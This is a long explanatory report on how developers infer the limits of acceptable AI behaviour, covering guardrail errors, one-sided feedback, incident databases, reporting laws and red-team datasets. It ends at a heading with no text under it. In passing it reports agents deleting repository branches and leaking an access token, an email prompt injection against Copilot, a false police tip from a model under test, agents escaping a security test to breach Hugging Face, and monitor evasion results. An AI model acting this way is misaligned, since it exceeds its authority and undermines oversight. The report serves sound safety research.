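# Learning the limits of acceptable AI behavior from incidents, refusals and edge cases

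## What a harm boundary is and why evidence about it is one-sided

AI systems now send messages, edit code and share files on people's behalf, and their developers have to teach them which of these actions are unacceptable. The harm boundary is the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in a given context. Developers rarely observe it directly, so they infer it from accidents, complaints, human interventions to stop a system, and a few difficult cases that someone has judged by hand. This evidence is a poor sample of the systems' everyday behavior.

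Whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on context. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an office agent that worked in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. One employee kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the agent posted a link to it. The agent had access to the file and the colleague belonged to the team, but the employee did not want anyone to see the poster yet, though they might have welcomed the same link a week later.

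A constraint is a formal statement of what is forbidden, kept separate from the system's goal. "Never share a file marked as a draft" is a constraint, but it would have protected the poster only if the employee had marked it as a draft. A constraint is someone's attempt to write down the harm boundary, which depends on what the people involved find acceptable.

A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks a system's inputs, outputs or actions. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that either allows or refuses each request, so it can go wrong in two ways. A missed harm (a false negative) occurs when the guardrail allows an unacceptable action, such as leaking a secret. An over-refusal (a false positive) occurs when it refuses an acceptable request, which blocks legitimate work.

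The number of errors of each kind depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in ordinary use that are unacceptable. If the base rate is 1 in 500, a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests will block about five of them for every unacceptable request it receives.

### Constraints in formal terms

Researchers usually express constraints within a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. In the definition that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives, it has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over time. The constrained version adds a cost c and a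 limit ε. Leaving aside a term that keeps the agent's choices somewhat random, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set the task as:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

For an office agent, r might be 1 for every request it fulfills and c might be 1 for every file it shares but should have withheld. A limit of zero makes the constraint hard, so the agent may make no unacceptable shares. A higher limit makes it soft and allows some, as long as their expected total stays under the limit. Because reward and cost are counted separately, a thousand useful shares cannot make up for a leak that breaks the limit. An engineer can still solve the problem by subtracting a penalty λc from the reward, but the limit then determines λ, so the engineer does not have to guess how much weight to give a leak.

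All of this requires someone to supply c. Liu and colleagues point out that in many real tasks the constraints are unknown and change with time and context, so some researchers try to infer them from the behavior of people who respect them, for instance by maximum likelihood.

### Four signals

Developers get evidence about the boundary from incidents, disputed refusals, human stops and labels on hard cases.

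An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Users, affected outsiders or the developer's own staff report it. Incidents provide evidence about the unacceptable side of the boundary, because the system acted when it should not have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such events for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A log like this leaves out the branches that the agent was right to delete.

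Users sometimes dispute a refusal, and a sound dispute shows that the request was on the acceptable side of the boundary. But few users do this, and many of those who do are wrong. Some of the best public figures are for account bans, a heavier measure than refusing a single request. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. There was roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about a tenth of the appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the bans without an appeal were mistakes.

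A human stop occurs when a user or supervisor interrupts the system or denies it permission. It is evidence that an action falls on the unacceptable side of the boundary, and it often comes before any damage. But people also interrupt an agent because it is slow or has misunderstood the task. According to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study, new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in about 9%.

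The absence of a stop is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Only 143 caught it. A developer who used approvals as labels would have marked a dangerous command as acceptable 910 times.

Labels on hard cases come from annotators or domain experts whom the developer asks to judge selected examples. Of the four signals, only these labels regularly cover both sides of the boundary. But the examples are selected because they are hard. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators labeled borderline prompts drawn from those that a strong guardrail model had misclassified. Such a set is informative about cases near the boundary, but it can't be used to estimate the base rate because it contains far more borderline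 prompts than ordinary traffic does.

### One-sided feedback

Feedback is one-sided when the true label is revealed after one decision (allow) but not after the other (refuse). If an agent shares a file, someone may notice any harm that follows, but if it refuses, nobody finds out what the recipient would have done with the file.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) named the problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, because a taster has to bite into an apple to learn whether it is bad. In their model, a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) keeps this rule and uses a star in the learner's history to mark each label left unknown by a rejection. A body of theory now addresses how many mistakes a learner must make under these conditions.

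The same structure appears wherever institutions select people. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, give the examples of a bank that sees repayment only from applicants it lends to, and a college that sees grades only from students it admits. They distinguish this from the better-known bandit problem, in which a learner always sees the loss from the action it picked. With one-sided feedback, the learner sees the label only when it accepts, and can then also work out the loss it would have incurred by rejecting. When it wrongly rejects, it incurs a loss it doesn't see.

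More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem in terms of probabilities. A developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X. A model that learns from observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of Y among cases that a human decision-maker let through (D = 1). The two can differ a great deal because the decision-maker often knew something not included in X. This is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases that occur. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, which distorts estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy when only selected patients go on to the definitive test.

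Developers of deployed systems usually get less feedback than the apple taster, who always learns whether an apple is good after biting it. An agent can share a file that it should have withheld without anyone noticing. If it refuses to share a file and the user disputes the refusal, developers get the user's argument that sharing would have been fine, and perhaps a reviewer's agreement, but they still don't see what would have happened.

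### An office agent with 100,000 requests

In this example with invented figures, an office agent receives 100,000 requests a month to share files, of which 200 are unacceptable, a base rate of 0.2%. It grants 99,000 requests and refuses 1,000. Users report some of the missed harms and dispute some of the over-refusals, and a reviewer confirms that every report and dispute is justified. Nobody supervises the agent as it works, and the developer has not paid for any annotation.

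| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 98,880 | 120 (users report 12) | 99,000 |
| Refused | 920 (users dispute 46) | 80 | 1,000 |
| Total | 99,800 | 200 | 100,000 |

The agent lets through 60% of the unacceptable requests (120 of 200) and refuses 0.9% of the acceptable ones (920 of 99,800). Neither rate can be calculated by the developer, which has only 58 labels (12 reports and 46 disputes), all marking errors. None of the 98,880 correct shares or 80 correct refusals has a label. The reported harm rate among shared files is 0.012% (12 of 99,000), but the true rate is ten times as high, at 0.12% (120 of 99,000).

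A new guardrail trained only on the 58 labels could learn to reverse whatever the agent did. That rule would fit the data perfectly, because every labeled share the agent made was unacceptable and every one it refused was acceptable. Over the whole month, the rule would block all 98,880 correct shares and release the 80 files that the agent rightly withheld. Unacceptable cases are also overrepresented in the labels, at 21%, which is about a hundred times the base rate.

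Developers who fill the gap by counting silence as approval will miss both unacceptable shares and mistaken refusals. Of the 98,988 file shares that nobody reported, 98,880 were acceptable, but the other 108 are the cases the developer needs to find. For refusals, the assumption is usually wrong. Users left 954 refusals undisputed, and 874 of those (92%) were mistakes.

### Why clean labels are scarce

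A large random sample of requests, each with a correct verdict, would solve most of these problems. Such samples are hard to get, partly because the verdict often depends on facts outside the action. *SameFact* (2026) demonstrates this with 300 matched pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair contain the same tool call and differ only in the fact that makes one acceptable and the other not. That fact may be whether someone authorized the call, whether an explicit rule permits it, what effect it has, or whether its audience and purpose fall within what people agreed to. An annotator who saw only the tool call would have no basis for labeling it.

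Blanket rules fail for the same reason. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) simulates conversations in which one party asks for personal details such as a home address or a bank account number. Sharing them is right only when the asker has a legitimate role and task, so always sharing and always withholding are each wrong in some conversations. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, where the same code upload can be routine or a leak depending on its destination. Anthropic's guardrail now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

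People disagree about what is acceptable even when they can see the context. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 participants nine versions of a message that disclosed private information, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named, and asked which versions they would accept. Two people who judged the same scenario from the same role, with the same kind of sender (human or AI), agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The scenarios all broke some general privacy norm, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

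Labels for safety training have a similar problem. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Using language models as annotators does not remove the problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in a safety dataset. Imperfect labels can still help. When *Paved with True Intents* replaced a dataset's original labels with its annotators' verdicts, the resulting classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

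Most cases also never reach a reviewer. Anthropic tested its guardrail on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's use of Claude Code, but on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The company says it had so few because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. The guardrail missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

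Random checks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of time when harms are rare. In the office example, reviewers would have to read about 825 shared files to find one missed harm. To find 12, as many as users report on their own, they would have to read 9,900 files, which would take 330 hours at two minutes each. If they also misjudged 1% of the acceptable files, they would wrongly flag 99 files alongside the 12 real harms.

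## Collecting incidents and near misses

Because random checks take so much time, developers and researchers learn of most AI failures only when somebody notices one and reports it. Public databases collect such reports, and a few governments require companies to file them. Some of the most useful reports describe near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody intervened or by luck. The news rarely covers near misses.

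### What the public databases contain

Researchers mostly draw on three public collections. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post. Editors then decide whether it describes a distinct incident and group it with any other reports of the same event. Each entry names the developer, the deployer and the people allegedly harmed. In September 2026 the newest entries included one about an AI scribe that reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record.

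The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts and reviews public submissions, but it has a wider scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites an entry about Adobe training an image model on competitors' images, which counts as an incident under only some definitions.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

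Around May 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in AIAAIC in May 2024. The AIM has about six times as many incidents as the AIID partly because it counts some more than once. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an event that stays in the news for longer can become several entries.

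### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Each filter removes some kinds of harm more than others.

An incident collection includes only harms that somebody can notice, so it misses slow and diffuse ones. If a credit-scoring model penalizes everyone in certain postcodes, for example, no single applicant can see that pattern from one rejection.

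A harm can be attributed to AI only if someone recognizes it as an AI failure. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model made the decision. Some cases of algorithmic bias come to light later, through lawsuits or academic surveys.

Collecting an incident requires a surviving record of it. Harms in unregulated fields often leave no institutional record, and logs of an AI agent's work may expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they normally stored nothing.

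An incident is disclosed only if the record of it reaches someone who reports it. Companies have little reason to publish faults they find in their own testing, and people who use AI at work or university without permission tend to hide it, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*.

An incident enters a database only if the database picks up a report of it. The AIID's volunteers and the AIM's news platform may both miss an event covered only by a local outlet in a language other than English.

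An event is in scope only if it fits the database's definition of an incident. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. A definition that requires actual harm also excludes near misses.

An event's chance of passing all six filters is the product of its chances at each one. If 1,000 events each have a 0.9 chance of passing each filter, about 531 reach the database (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531). If the chance is 0.4, only about 4 do (0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004). The higher chance might apply when an American chatbot's shocking answer goes viral, and the lower one might apply to the credit model. If the two kinds of event were equally common, the database would hold about 130 viral answers for every credit case. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, so these probabilities only illustrate how moderate losses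 at each filter compound.

### Who reports, and what gets reported

The AIID depends almost entirely on the media. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the database's 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports. The AIID's editors have invited developers and deployers to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have an official response.

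A small group of people makes most of the submissions to the AIID. When the database held 657 incidents, Agarwal and Nene found that one contributor had submitted 149 of them and that four named individuals had submitted about half. Richards and colleagues found that the most prolific submitters were current or former editors of the database, while most contributors had submitted a single report. By 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. The number of incidents added each month therefore depends partly on how much time a small group of volunteers has.

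The coverage also skews toward the United States and English. The United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's entries, compared with 5.9% for China and 2.3% for India. Some of that gap may reflect where companies deploy AI, but India has about four times as many people as the United States. The outlets that supplied the most reports to the AIID, led by The Guardian, were all American or British.

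Sensational subjects probably get more than their share of attention. Of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded, 198 involved malicious use, often deepfakes, and only 13 involved a failure of safety guardrails. They warn that the public understands deepfake impersonation easily and may overreport it, while guardrail problems may go underreported because companies don't have to publish what they find. The low count therefore doesn't show that guardrails rarely fail.

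### Why counts track reporting

The expected number of entries is the product of three quantities: how often people use a system, how often a use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. An increase in any of them can raise the count.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it. Their search of the AIM returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

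They then estimated the totals from published usage figures, mostly OpenAI's, which they assumed held for other chatbots too.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

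Each conversation had probably become safer, although chatbots would look far more dangerous from the entries alone. The estimates are rough. When the researchers simulated their uncertainty, 59% of the runs showed more exposure and less harm per conversation, and 32% showed no clear trend.

Databases can also add incidents years after they were reported in the news. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's newest incidents included a Kansas police lieutenant's use of license-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, which a local station had reported in October 2022.

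### What incident reports can establish

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, even if the database that holds it is biased. A detailed enough report can also show how it happened. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, but he had regulators' investigations to draw on, and most incidents in the AI Incident Database have none. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

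Frequency is much harder to establish. After removing duplicates and false reports, a researcher can treat the number of recorded harms as a minimum. The maximum depends on ρ, the share of harms that nobody reported:

true harms = recorded harms / (1 − ρ)

In the office example from the previous section, users reported 12 harms among 99,000 shared files. If the developer knows only that between 50% and 95% of harms go unreported, the true number lies between 24 and 240. If the unreported share could be as high as 99%, the upper bound rises to 1,200. With no limit on the unreported share, every file without a report might have caused harm, so the upper bound is uninformative.

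Underreporting also makes comparisons less certain. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, note that the bounds on a difference in harm rates widen as the unreported share grows. Suppose that another office agent also shares 99,000 files but draws 24 reports, twice as many as the original agent. If the unreported share for each agent could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the original agent could have caused 60 to 240 harms and the new one 120 to 480, so the new agent could be anywhere from half as harmful to eight times as harmful. But if users report the same share of harms for both agents, the new one is twice as harmful, whatever that share is. Mengesha and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare time periods, but it fails if media attention changes from one period to the next.

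Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. If one list has 60 cases, another has 50, and 30 appear on both, then the longer list contains 60% of the cases on the shorter one. This suggests that it contains about 60% of all cases, so there are about 100 in total. The method works only if the lists are independent. The AIID and the AIM rely on much of the same news coverage, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

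A rate also needs a denominator, the number of actions that could have gone wrong. The developer of the office agent can get the 99,000 from its logs, but public databases have no equivalent count.

Those logs should include failures that somebody caught. Srivastava and Sah split the chance of harm, P(H), into two parts:

P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F, A)

Here F is a failure of the system and A is the level of automation. In the paper's invented example, a bank's model handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, or 30. With almost no human review, 85% of the failures become incidents, or 25.5 a month. When people review the larger applications, only 15% do, or 4.5 a month. The model is no better, but a bank that counted only incidents would miss this. If it also logged the other 25.5 failures, which reviewers caught, it would see that the model still fails 30 times a month.

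### What to record when an agent fails

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and supporting code. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the label does not imply a humanlike mind.

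To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools. The table shows this information for an invented near miss in which an office agent tried to post a salary file to a company-wide channel. The last row adds an account of the harm that didn't happen, which is the most important part of a near-miss report.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | The salary file |
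|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Prompts, retrieved content, reasoning, attempted actions, guardrail results, times | An employee asked for "the team budget"; the agent found a salary file and tried to post it |
| System state | Exact version, settings, recent changes | An update two days earlier had changed the way the agent searches folders |
| Tools | Permissions, versions, state before and after | The agent could read the personnel folder, and the channel had 4,000 members |
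| Likely causes | System, contextual and cognitive | A faulty search update, a vague request and excessive access; the agent mistook salaries for a budget |
| What nearly happened | The attempted action, what stopped it, the likely harm | A guardrail for pay data blocked the post; otherwise 4,000 people could have seen their colleagues' salaries |

A news story about this event might say only that an AI agent almost leaked salaries. Someone reading the full record could identify several possible fixes, such as removing the agent's access to the personnel folder or undoing the update.

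Public information about real cases often doesn't show why a model misbehaved. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories don't show whether the model failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or recognized them and complied anyway. The model's reasoning trace might help, although traces don't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

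Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports contain redacted logs and that developers keep complete logs for investigators. How long developers keep these logs matters because a failure can take more than 30 days to surface. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Hoefer notes that Anthropic took about two months to detect that a model under test had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

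Companies also run their own reporting schemes. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can attach a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching log. This gives OpenAI far better evidence than a news story would, but outsiders can't analyze it. The company may also miss harm to people who never used the product. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that no single actor can see every sign of harm, so several parties need to monitor for it.

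### Reporting duties in late 2026

Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the European Union, California and New York had passed AI-specific laws that require incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The US federal government has begun to set up its own reporting process. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the process.

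The day after that appointment, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an incident need not harm anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

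| Scheme | What companies report | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Other systems, near misses and many harms that most people would call serious |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few frontier developers | Smaller harms and all other companies |
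| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| White House process | Breaches, hacks and other incidents involving advanced models | Unclear while officials design the process |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | Actions that an attacker induced, for example with hidden instructions |

The thresholds exclude some alarming events. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a security test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The 120 files that the office agent wrongly shared each month would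 fall far below California's threshold.

Incident reporting misses some events because of who built or runs the system. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticizes New York's law for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. When others download an open model and run it themselves, its developer may never see what goes wrong.

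A reporting law also acts on only part of the funnel. Even if it guaranteed disclosure and sent every report straight to a regulator, eliminating losses at the disclosure and capture filters, the company would still have to detect the event, attribute it to AI, keep a record and judge that the law covered it. With these four filters still at 0.4, about 26 of 1,000 events would be recorded instead of 4.

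### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the 2026 testing incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies breached and the AI firms' own disclosures, even though reporting laws were in force. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. These would help with recording and attribution, which a duty to report does not fix.

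Near misses can also provide more evidence than incidents. In the credit example with human review, the bank would have more than five caught failures to study for each one that took effect. Near misses may also reveal a recurring weakness before anyone gets hurt.

One objection is that companies and regulators would have to handle too many reports of little value. The office agent refused 1,000 requests in a month, and only 80 of those requests were unacceptable. If every refusal counted as a near miss, 92% of the reports would describe an agent blocking legitimate work. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) warns that people can't process every event by hand, and proposes a category for variants of a known incident. The severity scores that the federal guidance recommends would help identify which cases need a full record. A regulator could ask for monthly totals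 of the rest, which would also provide a denominator for calculating incident rates. These measures answer much of the objection if the law defines a near miss more narrowly than "anything the guardrail blocked."

Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps anyone suing or prosecuting the company. A company that fears this may write vague reports or avoid looking for problems. GovAI proposes a trial of safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. *Indexing AI Risks* suggests creating a separate tier for events that may not qualify as incidents and waiving penalties for those who disclose them. Such protection could deprive injured people of evidence they need in court. This is less of a concern for near misses, where usually nobody has been injured, so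 they are a sensible place to try the protection.

Since the 1970s, pilots, controllers and others in aviation have sent confidential reports of close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

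This system is voluntary, so it supports the case for confidentiality more directly than the case for GovAI's mandate. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose combining mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents with a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST modeled on the aviation system.

A purely voluntary reporting scheme would be weaker for AI than for aviation. A pilot who sees a close call can report it without the airline's help, but the evidence of an AI agent's near miss is often in logs that only the developer or its customer can read. Anonymity is also harder to protect when only a few companies build the most advanced models, because technical details may reveal which one filed the report. These differences are reasons to make some reporting mandatory, at least for serious near misses. Even then, the reports would not show how often near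 misses occur. NASA gives the same warning about its aviation database, because it doesn't know how many close calls go unreported.

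## Choosing red-team prompts and reading their results

Incident reports arrive only after an AI system has failed in use. Developers look for failures earlier through red teaming, the search for inputs that make a system behave unacceptably. Testers write or collect prompts, run them on a model and judge the responses. Many then publish their prompts as datasets, which other developers use to test or train their own models.

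A red-team dataset, like an incident report, can prove that a failure is possible. But it is weak evidence of how often that failure happens in ordinary use, because testers search where they expect to find failures.

### Building a red-team dataset

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from interviews. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, 12 of whom had created datasets and 10 of whom had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the answers describe academic practice better than practice at the large AI companies.

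Testers begin by choosing which harms to look for. People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its categories. One interviewee drew on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and concentrated on illegal activity because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another, building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Some researchers fix their categories in advance (one had 22), which makes results easier to compare but can leave out harms that nobody expected. Others sort the failures afterwards, so the categories depend on the researcher's own judgment.

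The format of a test also limits which harms it can find. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 tested single prompts and responses, and only three tested longer conversations. Single prompts can't reveal a failure that builds up over several turns or steps, and most of an office agent's tasks take several steps.

The testers' own knowledge limits what they find. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that only a specialist can judge whether an answer about making poison gas is accurate. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including company testers, outside contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. One interviewee's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Few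 interviewees had drawn on research about users, and when asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave answers as different as teenagers, people who believe others easily, and the company's own customers.

Employers narrowed the search further by using lists of words. One tester at a social media company checked a comment-writing bot against a fixed list of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond the list. An expert on a government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce them. A model can pass a test like this and still cause harm with words that aren't on the list.

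Eleven of the interviewees said that testing started only after the product had been built, and four said it sometimes started just before release, when a serious flaw is most expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. When testers reached the internal systems of a weather-prediction product, managers ordered them to stop. If managers often interfere like this, a company's test results are least likely to include the flaws that cost the most to fix.

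### Keeping only the prompts that worked

After a round of testing, researchers often discard the prompts that the model handled well. One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful response. This makes later tests cheaper but distorts their results.

Suppose testers write 2,000 prompts and model A responds unacceptably to 100 of them. They publish those 100 and discard the rest. Model B would also have failed on 100 of the original prompts, but only 30 of those are in the published set. On the published dataset, A fails 100% of the time and B 30%. B looks more than three times as safe, although both models would fail equally often on the full set.

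Selecting prompts that succeeded can also make a useless fix look effective, because a model's response to the same prompt varies from run to run. Several interviewees had seen prompts succeed once and then fail. In the extreme case, each of the 2,000 prompts has a 5% chance of success on every run. About 100 succeed the first time, but only about five of those succeed again. A developer who retested the unchanged model on those 100 prompts would see its failure rate drop from 100% to about 5%. To avoid crediting a fix with this drop, the developer needs to rerun the old model on the same prompts as the new one.

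If testers keep revising their prompts until they defeat one model, the prompts become tailored to that model's weaknesses, and other models may do well only because their weaknesses are different. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reduces this risk by trying new prompts on models from several families and favoring those on which the models disagree. Each prompt's score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass it, so the score is highest when half pass and zero when all pass or all fail. This is a sensible way to rank models, but the failure rate on the selected prompts depends on the selection rule and doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. The safety prompts also start from incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, so gaps in incident reporting carry over to them.

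When Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models on fresh safety prompts, the order was almost unrelated to the models' order on an existing leaderboard. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.016. Most of the disagreement arose because the leaderboard averaged seven tests of whether a model refused harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contained harmful language. Removing the two language tests raised tau to 0.670. The old tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated some models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model handled 93.8% of the new prompts safely and the largest only 85.5%, but their leaderboard scores differed by only 1.1 points.

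The source of the test cases also affects how well a guardrail appears to perform. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, evaluated a monitor that reviews an agent's actions. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

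### Inheriting a classifier's definition of harm

Large red-team projects produce more responses than people can read. One interviewee had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats. Researchers therefore use existing safety classifiers to pick out the harmful cases, so the dataset leaves out any harmful cases the classifiers miss.

One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study used two such filters. OpenAI's moderation tool selected suspicious prompts from existing conversations, then Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged those that had drawn harmful responses. Another interviewee said the project had inherited its definition of toxicity from an earlier dataset.

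Both filters would probably remove the office agent's link to the poster that its owner wasn't ready to show, because neither the request nor the reply contained anything offensive.

The loss is hard to notice from the dataset alone. Suppose a model gives 100 unacceptable responses and an existing classifier recognizes 70 of them. A developer builds a test set from those 70 and uses it to evaluate a new guardrail that flags the same responses as the old classifier. The guardrail catches 100% of the cases in the test set but only 70% of the original cases. Human review of the 70 wouldn't reveal the problem because the classifier discarded the other 30, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of the discarded responses.

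Human reviewers also find mistakes that a dataset's users would otherwise repeat. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another standard test set, after disagreeing with their labels. But only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation of model responses, and most of the interviewees had no specific criteria for choosing the evaluators.

### From a test set to ordinary use

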